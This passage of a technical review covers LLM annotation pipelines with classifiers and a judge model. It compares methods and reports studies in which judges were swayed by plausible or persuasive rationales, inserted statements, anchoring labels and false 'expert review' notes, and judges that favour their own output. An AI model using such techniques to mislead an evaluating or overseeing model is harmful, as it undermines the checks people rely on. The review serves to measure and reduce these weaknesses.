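| **Three classifiers and a judge** | 67.5% | 3.4 |
| **A planner that divides the task among workers** | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| **Debate between classifiers** | 59.8% | 10.1 |

Debate cost ten times as much as one classifier and lowered accuracy by 7 points. According to the study, the arguments often drifted from the guidelines, and the classifiers moved towards agreement whether or not the agreed answer was right. The planner failed because it divided up rules that a classifier needs to read together, so the workers lacked the information to settle borderline cases.

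The two studies used different tasks and models, which could explain their conflicting results. Another possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues' classifiers used their discussions to revise the codebook, so an argument about one text could also improve the labels of later texts, whereas an ordinary debate affects only the text in dispute.

### Better rules compared with more reviewers

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* also tests a system that learns rules from its mistakes. The system has three classifiers and a judge, and starts with 200 labelled texts for each task. When a classifier gets one of them wrong, the system finds two similar texts that it got right. A model compares the three and writes a rule for telling such cases apart. The system keeps a rule only if at least two errors support it. Later prompts include relevant rules and the examples behind them. The system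 also rewrites the prompt of any classifier or judge that caused an error.

One task involved sorting payments by purpose. One bill listed the merchant as "Convenience Retail Store" but was titled "Personal Transfer Receipt". The basic pipeline labelled it as a transfer. The system with learned rules labelled it as daily necessities, because one of its rules gives a merchant's line of business priority over the bill's wording. All five human annotators had also chosen daily necessities.

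Over seven datasets, including three with images, the study's average accuracies were:

| Method | One classifier | Three classifiers and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| **Similar labelled examples in the prompt** | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| **Automatically improved prompts** | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| **Rules learned from contrasting examples** | not reported | 74.7% |

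Replacing one classifier with three and a judge raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Giving a single classifier similar examples raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, making it more accurate than the basic pipeline with a judge. The learned rules added another 4.5 points over the best previous result. Removing these rules from the full system lowered accuracy on four text tasks from 71.8% to 68.1%.

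So most of the improvement came from telling the models more about where the boundaries between labels lie. The study does not report results for a plain vote among the three classifiers or for a single classifier using the learned rules, either of which would help show whether the judge was necessary. Learning the rules cost about $101 per task, compared with $66 for the earlier method of improving prompts, but a team pays this once rather than for each text.

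### The cost of review

A pipeline with three classifiers and a judge makes four calls per text, and the judge's prompt is often the longest because it contains the proposals. The pipeline can still be cheaper than human labelling. Negi and colleagues estimate $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence for three classifications and an adjudication, against about $0.55 for one human pass in another study. Their adjudication took 25 to 59 seconds, compared with 64 to 78 seconds for a classifier's pass. In MAFA, the judge added about four seconds to a 13-second process on the bank's own messages. Hegazy and colleagues' cost figures are less useful because they conflict, with $0.003 per query in one place and $0.034 per thousand queries in another.

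A larger judge is not always worth the extra cost. Plum and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini on 500 test sentences, and the two models gave the same answer for every sentence. Reviewing the whole collection cost about $25 with GPT-5-mini and would have cost about $180 with GPT-5.

None of these studies compares the full pipeline with a single model on the same budget. A team with a budget of four calls per text can use its own reference labels to compare three classifiers with a judge, a vote among the same three classifiers, and a more expensive model that labels each text once. The vote needs no extra calls if the team has saved the classifiers' first labels. The test should also include a single classifier with better examples in its prompt, since that did well above.

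The team can also limit review to the labels that need it. In the tutoring study, praise was easy to recognise and verification could improve its labels only slightly, while revoicing was hard to recognise. If 95% of a classifier's "praise" labels are right but only 60% of its "revoicing" labels are, the judge with a 40% correction rate and a 5% damage rate would make the "praise" labels less accurate and the "revoicing" labels more accurate. Sending the judge only the "revoicing" labels would save money and avoid damaging the "praise" labels, provided the team has enough reference labels to measure both rates for each group.

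## What happens when the judge reads the classifiers' reasoning

A team has to choose which labels to send to the judge and what the judge reads about each one. Every judge needs the text and the codebook. The team can also show it the proposed labels, with or without the classifiers' rationales. Many pipelines include both labels and rationales, but few studies compare this with the other options. For example, Ahtisham and colleagues tested cross-verification in which the second model always saw the first model's rationale, so their results can't show whether the rationale helped.

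Rationales can help the judge find mistakes. In the Berlin Wall example, Classifier B's rationale did this by citing an apology. The judge can also use a rationale to see that a classifier had no evidence for its label, or to find the relevant passage in a long court ruling.

But a better-written rationale could have hidden the same mistake. Suppose Classifier B had written that the chatbot accepted the objection, apologised for its error and so withdrew its original answer. That rationale appeals to the right rule and sounds reasonable, but the chatbot's reply still gives 1989. A judge that reads the rationale before the reply may look for a concession, find one and agree.

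### Answers judged with and without their reasoning

The effect is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge whether answers were right, once seeing only the question and answer and once also seeing the answering model's reasoning. The questions came from two factual and two maths datasets, 500 from each. The judges had no reference answers and gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own.

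On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of its answers right. When the same model acted as the judge, it passed 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of the reasoning, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. The last two columns below convert the study's figures into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones:

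| Judge (without → with reasoning) | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers after reading the reasoning, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Its overall agreement with the truth rose only because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 became too strict on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Reading the reasoning raised the share of right answers it rejected from 38% to 68%, and its agreement with the truth fell slightly.

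The wording of the prompt may explain some of this strictness. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, and "uncertain" counted as a rejection. The study's examples of Qwen3-8B's reasoning include expressions of doubt such as "Hmm" and "I need to make sure", which could make a judge less certain about a correct answer.

Strong judges did much worse when they read reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1. Seeing it raised the share of that model's wrong answers on Natural Questions that Claude accepted from 12% to 63%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong. A judge that is not misled by one classifier's reasoning may therefore still be misled by another's.

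A judge that accepts every answer can look accurate when most answers are right. On school maths, including the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of the answers were right, and with the reasoning it accepted nearly every answer, including 87% of the wrong ones. On 140 harder maths answers, half of them right, including the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

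Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to see what affected the judges' decisions. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right. Inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, cut Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The statements had less effect at the end. Making one of them false, by changing 365 days to 100, lowered GPT-4o's pass rate further, to 13.4%, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

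None of the inserted statements affected whether the answer was right, so the judges were partly reacting to how well the reasoning flowed. In a labelling pipeline, a clumsy rationale could lead the judge to reject a correct label.

### Plausible and empty explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that take images as well as text as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote plain explanations, which only gave reasons for the answer, and persuasive ones, which each used one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or appeals to experts.

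| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| **Plain** | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| **Persuasive** | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| **Empty** | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| **Taken from another question** | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain explanation made wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less likely to be rejected, and a deliberately persuasive one had no greater effect. Removing persuasive language from rationales would therefore probably not help a judge much.

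The empty explanation was included to test whether any explanation at all makes judges lenient. It contained general phrases about examining the image carefully and considering all relevant factors, but nothing specific about the question or the answer. Judges rejected slightly more wrong answers with it than with no explanation. The control is imperfect because the text ended by stating only "moderate confidence", which may have discouraged acceptance. But reasoning taken from another question didn't make judges lenient either, which suggests that they were responding to specific support for the answer they were judging.

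Plain explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (d′) from how reluctant it is to accept an answer (c):

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

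The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With the average rates in the table, a plain explanation raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and also found a clear drop in c, meaning that the judges became more lenient, but no clear change in d′, which measures how well they tell right from wrong.

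When judges read an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open-weight models but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%.

The commercial models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might be less swayed by explanations at higher ones. When six open-weight judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, plain explanations raised their average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 when they answered directly.

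### From answers to labels

A judge reviewing a label can check the rationale against the text and the codebook, which are both in its prompt. When a judge doesn't know the answer to a factual question, it can't look it up, so the reasoning may be its only evidence. The multimodal study is closer to labelling because the judges always had the image, but explanations still made most of them more lenient. Neither study gave judges a codebook or a choice between competing labels, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a labelling pipeline.

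The effect on accuracy also depends on how many labels are right to begin with. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of yes-or-no labels right, and every label the judge rejects is reversed. If the judge rejected right and wrong labels at the average rates in the multimodal study, its review would lower accuracy to 73% without explanations and 82% with plain explanations. Accuracy falls less with explanations because the judge reverses fewer right labels, even though it also corrects fewer wrong ones.

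With Claude's rates on Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 89% without the reasoning and 60% with it. Both sets of rates come from hard questions, so a judge would probably do better on ordinary labels. But rationales can make a judge either more lenient or stricter, and a team can't tell from the change in the judge's rejections alone whether accuracy has improved.

### The pull of a proposed label

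A proposed label can influence the judge even without a rationale. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that 25% of African countries were in the UN, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring directly on labels. People had labelled 441 messages from messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 then labelled them again, either with no earlier result or with a note giving a wrong label as the earlier result.

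For the 222 messages the classifier had mislabelled, the note contained the classifier's wrong label, and the share that GPT-4.1 corrected fell from 21.6% without the note to 11.3% with it. For the other 219 messages, the note contained a randomly assigned wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label shown on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the note. The note also included an attempt number and described the message as a revision, so the label may not explain the whole effect. But mentioning a revision without giving a label did not reduce corrections.

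Hiding the labels would not have made GPT-4.1 a useful judge here. Without the note, it still gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 65.8% of the classifier's errors. It was right on 215 of the 441 messages, four fewer than the classifier.

The study showed GPT-4.1 only the classifier's wrong labels, and GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of them. In a good pipeline, most of the labels a judge sees are right, and anchoring would help keep the judge from changing those. If GPT-4.1 had also seen the classifier's 219 right labels and changed fewer than 29 of them, its accuracy would have been higher than when it labelled without the note.

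The source and wording of an earlier verdict can also affect the judge's decision. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. A false note about an earlier expert review made a judge reverse up to 40% of the verdicts it otherwise got right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the note, they had usually checked the work and reached the right conclusion before overriding it.

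Brown and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.6 mark which categories of error an agent's work contained, a task much like labelling. A note asserting that an error was present influenced it far more than a note asking it to check for that error. Confident notes influenced it more than tentative ones. Notes attributed to an expert influenced it most, and notes attributed to another language model influenced it least, though still substantially. A pipeline could therefore pass on a classifier's point as a question, such as whether the reply still gives 1989, without saying how confident the classifier was.

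Seeing existing labels can influence human reviewers too. *Poli-Bias* (2026) warns that showing its annotators an earlier judge's assessment inflates their agreement with similar judges. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer.

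### Reducing the influence of labels and rationales

One remedy is blind-first review, in which the judge first labels the text with only the codebook to guide it, and the pipeline saves that label. If it matches the classifiers' label, the pipeline accepts it. If not, the pipeline calls the judge again, this time with the proposed labels and rationales, to get a final decision. The team can then count how often seeing them led the judge to correct a wrong label and how often it led the judge to abandon a right one.

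*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes hiding only the conversation that produced a result from hiding the original instructions as well. For labelling, the judge should not see the classifier's reasoning in the first call, but it still needs the codebook.

None of these studies tests a full blind-first review. Several test cheaper changes to a single prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Judge | Mistakes it aims to reduce | Other effect |
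|---|---|---|---|
| **Do not defer to an earlier verdict** | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Right verdicts overturned: 18% → 5% | Wrong verdicts corrected: 30% → 12% |
| **Cite evidence for every requirement** | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Right verdicts overturned: 18% → 16% | Wrong verdicts corrected: 30% → 19% |
| **Disregard earlier results** | GPT-4.1 | Right labels changed to the wrong one shown: 10.2% → 4.3% | Classifier errors corrected: 11.3% → 22.5% |
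| **Reason step by step** | GPT-4.1 | Right labels changed to the wrong one shown: 10.2% → 13.4% | Classifier errors corrected: 11.3% → 22.5% |
| **Decide on your own answer first** | Ten multimodal judges | Wrong answers accepted: 75.6% → 72.5% | Right answers rejected: 11.3% → 13.3% |
| **Be conservative about accepting** | Ten multimodal judges | Wrong answers accepted: 75.6% → 69.6% | Right answers rejected: 11.3% → 14.3% |

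Telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer prevented most of the harm, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful corrections. The note in that study always contradicted the judge's own verdict, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so the instruction may work less well against other influences.

The warning to disregard earlier results helped GPT-4.1 with labels, but it did not reduce anchoring in a separate test with numerical scores. It also raised corrections from 21.6% to 29.7% even when there was no earlier note to disregard, so some of its benefit with labels may be unrelated to anchoring.

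Telling the judges to decide on an answer first is much weaker than blind-first review. They had already received the explanation, and the prompt allowed them to output only a verdict, so they could not write down their own answer. Without explanations, the judges accepted 59.8% of the wrong answers. Explanations raised that rate by 16 points, and the instruction reversed only about 3 of them. Separate calls would at least keep the explanation out of the first decision, but the judge could still defer to it in the second call, as the Claude judges did after reaching the right conclusion.

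Requiring citations may work better when the judge has to collect them before scoring. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this method, called Proof-Before-Preference, on judges that compared summaries. The judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only those notes. This made judges markedly less sensitive to misleading tags about who wrote each summary. Brown and colleagues' evidence requirement had no such locked stage, which may partly explain why it helped so little, although the tasks also differed. A judge checking labels would write notes that quote the relevant words of the text beside the codebook rule that applies to them.

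Showing the judge rationales for opposing labels could also help. Explanations mainly made judges more willing to accept the answer being explained, so the effects of two opposing rationales might partly cancel out. None of these experiments tests this. The classifiers would also supply opposing rationales only when they disagree. When they agree, the pipeline could ask a model to make the best case for a different label, but that could persuade the judge to change a correct label.

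A team with a few hundred reference labels can test these choices by running the judge on the same texts with no proposed labels, with labels only, and with labels and rationales. The team should compare the correction and damage rates separately for texts on which the classifiers agreed, because when they agree on a wrong label, all the rationales support it.

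## Invented labels and evidence, and what catches them

A judge that relies on a rationale can be misled by evidence the classifier made up. Researchers call such output hallucination, but they use the word loosely. Farquhar and colleagues, who helped develop a detection method described below, use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist under every rewording of the question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids "hallucination" as ambiguous and refers to errors instead.

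For labelling, the most useful definition is output with no basis in the text or the codebook. It takes three forms, which differ from an ordinary misjudgment. The examples all concern the Berlin Wall reply, which apologised but still gave 1989:

| Problem | Example | Cheapest check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Label outside the codebook** | The classifier returns "partly" when the codebook allows only "yes" and "no". | A list of permitted labels |
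| **Quotation absent from the text** | The classifier returns "yes" and quotes the reply as "I was wrong about 1989". | Exact matching |
| **Invented fact or rule** | The classifier returns "yes" because "the codebook counts any apology as giving in". | Comparison across samples, if the invention varies |
| **Ordinary misjudgment** | The classifier returns "yes" and quotes "You are right!", which is in the reply but doesn't drop the claim. | Comparison across samples, if the label varies |

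A judge can in principle find all four, but it costs more than the code checks and makes mistakes of its own.

### Permitted labels and exact quotations

A pipeline can check each label against the permitted list and ask the model again if there is no match. Many model providers also offer a setting that restricts the model's output to the permitted labels. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) recommends testing, before a project starts, whether a model returns only permitted labels and can recall the codebook's definitions and examples. Three small open-weight models did well on these tests.

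A permitted label can still be wrong. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had models label health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed, and write evidence for each label. The best run from each of three types of system returned permitted labels at least 99.8% of the time, but only 46% to 54% of the labels were right. Restricting the output can also hide difficult cases, because a classifier that would have answered "partly" returns a "yes" or "no" that looks like any other. Including an "unclear" option in the codebook avoids this.

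Invented quotations seem to be much more common than invented labels. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a model read descriptions of about 410,000 species and recorded traits such as temperature range and toxicity. The model had to quote a phrase for each value or leave the value blank, and it left 37% blank. Of the 6.8 million values it proposed, code rejected 0.14% for breaking the rules on permitted traits and values, and 15.1% because the quotation was not in the description.

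Some rejected quotations may have been real but inexact. Wang later searched the descriptions for the quotations in the accepted records and found only 90.1% of them, although all should have passed the first check. Some of the missing quotations came from structured fields outside the text he searched, and the database had altered the quotation marks in others. The structured fields account for at most 46% of the failures, so the accepted records may still include some invented quotations.

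In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a model that was coding interviews shortened a real quotation with an ellipsis, as researchers often do. Exact matching would reject the shortened quotation. A pipeline can reduce these false alarms by ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and by matching the words on each side of an ellipsis separately. It can also number the sentences, ask the classifier for a sentence number, and use a program to copy that sentence from the source, so the classifier can't invent the words.

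Wang also checked 100 records by hand and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them. But support is less certain when a label depends on interpretation, as with "You are right!". The search should also cover only the chatbot's reply, because a classifier could otherwise quote the user's words as evidence that the chatbot gave in.

Code can accept the quotations it matches and leave the rest to a model. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested both checks on papers written by AI agents, in which the numbers should be traceable to the agents' recorded results. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 claims, 91 of them correctly, and found 97% of the traceable claims. The code and the model both accepted 52 claims, 51 of them correctly, but those 51 were only 54% of the traceable claims. The paper recommends using the model to sort the remaining claims for human review, not to make the final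 decision.

### Applying the rules in code

Matching works less well for rules because classifiers usually paraphrase the codebook. Code can confirm that the codebook has a rule 4, but not that the classifier has described it correctly. A pipeline can avoid this problem by having code apply the rule.

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a system of this kind for checking records against an organisation's requirements. The system fixes in advance which combinations of checks justify each conclusion, and a separate program rejects any conclusion that the recorded checks don't justify. On 480 tasks, an agent with the requirements in its prompt reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time, while the full system reported none.

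For the chatbot replies, the classifier would record only whether the claim was maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced, and code would return "yes" for the last two. An invented rule about apologies could no longer turn "maintained" into a "yes", although the classifier could still record the wrong outcome. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee has the same limit, since it depends on the individual checks being right. Most of their checks read database fields, which is much easier than interpreting a reply.

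Refusing unjustified conclusions can also leave a system with too little to report. With refusal alone, one agent scored 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions, because it often stopped before completing the checks needed for a stronger conclusion. Directing it to the missing checks, and running them automatically if it stopped early, raised the score to 59.2, the maximum possible on those tasks.

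### Comparing several samples

Sampling-based detection was designed for cases with no trusted text to check against. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers from the same model. It assumes that invented claims vary more between answers than facts the model learned in training.

Semantic entropy, introduced in the same year, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the usual steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form, where p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group k, the formula is:

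SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ)

Suppose a classifier explains its label for the Berlin Wall reply ten times. Seven explanations state that the reply kept 1989, and three state that it withdrew the date. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61, which suggests that something is wrong. If all ten wrongly state that the reply withdrew the date, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct.

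*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on seven sets of questions and extraction tasks. All the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset. The paper scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on answers from GPT-5.4.

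The grouping method probably explains part of this failure. The 99% figure comes from summaries of financial texts, where the grouping software can rate two long answers as nearly identical even when they give different numbers. On that dataset, a measure that kept small differences between GPT-5.4's answers scored 0.75, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. A measure based on the probabilities of the model's words did better than semantic entropy on all seven datasets, but it also missed many of the model's high-confidence errors.

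Tan and colleagues separated errors that varied across 15 samples from errors that all 15 repeated. Across four small models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores largely follow from the definition, since a repeated error has almost no entropy and a right answer can't have much less. They also found that larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

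A second model can expose some of these repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The overlap would probably be larger for labels, because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from.

Code can find invented labels by checking them against the codebook, and invented quotations by checking them against the text. This takes less work than comparing several of the classifier's answers for the same text, which is mainly useful for catching invented facts and rules. That comparison can miss an invention the classifier repeats, since a classifier that treats every apology as giving in may invent the same supporting rule each time.

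### Inventions that the judge adds

A vote can return only a label that at least one classifier proposed. It removes a label that only one of three classifiers invented, but keeps an invented label that most of them share. A judge that may write its own answer can add a label, quotation or rule that no classifier proposed. Negi and colleagues' adjudicator often added something new to its four-part opinions, though many of these additions may have been correct. A pipeline should therefore run the same code checks on the judge's output as on the classifiers'.

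### How well judges detect hallucinations

Three studies compare judge models with people. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on records of AI agents doing simulated industrial maintenance. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested one on answers to bank customers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) had GPT-5 flag sections of medical answers for medical experts and fact-checkers to review. All three judges checked generated answers or agent runs, not labels and rationales.

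| Study | Material checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Badave and colleagues** | 224 agent runs | 79.7% | 92.2% |
| **Stoianov and colleagues** | 1,025 customer-support answers | 83% | 74% |
| **Cecil and Freedman** | About 1,700 sections of medical answers | 90% | 71% to 80% |

The first two results look less impressive given how common errors were. People found hallucinations in 68% of the agent runs, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.855 for the judge. The judge also flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, and its kappa was only 0.456. Stoianov and colleagues' figures imply that people flagged about 69% of the support answers, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.82, higher than the judge's 0.78. That judge's kappa was 0.378, and it flagged about a third of the clean answers.

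These false alarms would matter more in a labelling pipeline, where inventions are probably rarer. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rationales contain an invention. At the rates from the agent runs, the judge would find about 460 of them and wrongly flag about 4,800 others, so only 9% of its warnings would be right.

The judge was also weakest at catching the problem most like invented evidence, a reference to something absent from the earlier steps. It identified 3 of the 17 runs in which people found such a reference, compared with 50 of the 65 in which they found factual hallucinations. The judge's prompt had places for the agent's thinking and final response but no separate place for tool results, which may have made invented references harder to recognise.

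Human labels can also be wrong. Stoianov and colleagues reviewed all 291 disagreements between the judge and the human labels. In 70 cases, people had flagged currency symbols that the annotation software had corrupted. In another 40, the judge had correctly flagged missing information that people overlooked. Correcting these labels raised kappa to 0.619, though reviewing disagreements alone can only raise agreement. The judge still missed 103 substantive errors.

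Cecil and Freedman's results depend even more on the reference labels. The judge's precision was 2% when measured against sections on which the first annotators all agreed, and 90% after experts or fact-checkers had reviewed the disputed sections. Individual first annotators had found only about 20% of the errors. But the judge had helped choose which sections to review, and the reviewers read its comments, so its measured precision and recall are probably too high. New runs that had not contributed to the selection scored lower but still found far more errors than a single annotator.

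The choice of judge can more than triple the measured hallucination rate. When Stoianov and colleagues gave four judges the same answers from one agent, the judges flagged between 4.5% and 14.5% of them. All four ranked that agent below a second one, so the comparison was more reliable than the rates. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar gap between two automatic checkers, which flagged 28.8% and 11.0% of the same 2,000 claims as unsupported. Only 8.7% of the claims were flagged by both.

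Rationales that discuss other classifiers are another source of false alarms. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined a test in which agents planned a trip and one had the wrong destination. The measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents could read each other's messages, but in 49 of 50 messages from the other agents, the wrong destination appeared only as someone else's claim. The labels in this re-examination also came from language models, and people have not yet checked them. A judge could make the same mistake with a rationale that correctly rejects another classifier's invented quotation, and exact matching would flag it too. The classifier should therefore list its own evidence separately from any quotation it disputes.

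No published study seems to measure how often a labelling pipeline invents evidence before and after a judge's review. The nearest comparison here is from customer support, where having GPT-5.5 check and revise its own draft reduced the share of responses flagged for hallucinations from 17.5% to 15.8%, but also reduced the share that addressed the customer's need from 86.0% to 82.9%. GPT-5.5 also judged the responses on both measures.

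A labelling team could run the missing test on its own pipeline if it saves the rationales from before and after review. Code can count the unmatched quotations in each set, and a person can check a sample for invented facts and rules. The count should include cases where the final label is right, because the judge may correct a label and still repeat the false evidence in its justification.

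## Judges that favour their own output

In the customer-support test above, GPT-5.5 wrote the replies, revised them and then judged the result. A model that judges its own output may show self-preference, which means rating that output higher than its quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards output from other models by the same developer. Either can arise in a labelling pipeline when the judge is also one of the classifiers, or is from the same developer as one of them. Negi and colleagues, for example, used their best classifier as the adjudicator.

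"Preference" here means a pattern in a model's verdicts. The word doesn't imply that the model has a notion of itself, or even that it can recognise its own output.

### Telling bias from a better answer

How often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of bias, because that answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was for answers that were better.

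With checkable answers, a researcher can keep only the pairs in which the judge's answer is wrong and its rival's is right. Every vote for the judge's own answer is then a mistake, but authorship may not be the reason for it. A judge that couldn't solve a question may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question:

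self-preference = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

They reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original methods remained. On a general-knowledge exam, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62% and for other models' wrong answers with about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference.

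Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but a researcher can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. If outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is two places. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show why this works better than comparing the scores one judge gives to different answers. They had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families in pairs, and no judge saw an answer it had written itself. The figures are the average share of support in each comparison:

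| Family | Its own judge's support for it | Its own judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5** | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| **Llama 3.1** | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| **Gemma 2** | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| **Yi 1.5** | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first column with the last gives a family preference of 7.6 points for both judges. Comparing the first two columns makes the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

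Let b be how much better or worse than average a family's answers are, and g the extra support they get from their own family's judge. With four families, the first comparison measures 4/3 × (b + g) and the second measures 4/3 × g, so only the second is unaffected by answer quality.

A third option is statistical adjustment. The researcher fits a model that estimates how strict each judge is and how good each source's output is, then checks whether judges score their own output higher than those estimates predict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead measures quality with outside "gold" judges, so its results depend on whether those judges are right.

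### The first evidence that models recognise their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and chose the better one or, in a separate test, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

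The study had no human ratings of the summaries to compare with the models' choices. Part of its evidence was that two models judging the same pairs each favoured their own summaries, and they can't both be right. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the test with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points. The rerun showed no sign of self-preference in either model, but it had only 59 to 173 usable examples per test and depended on GPT-5's judgment.

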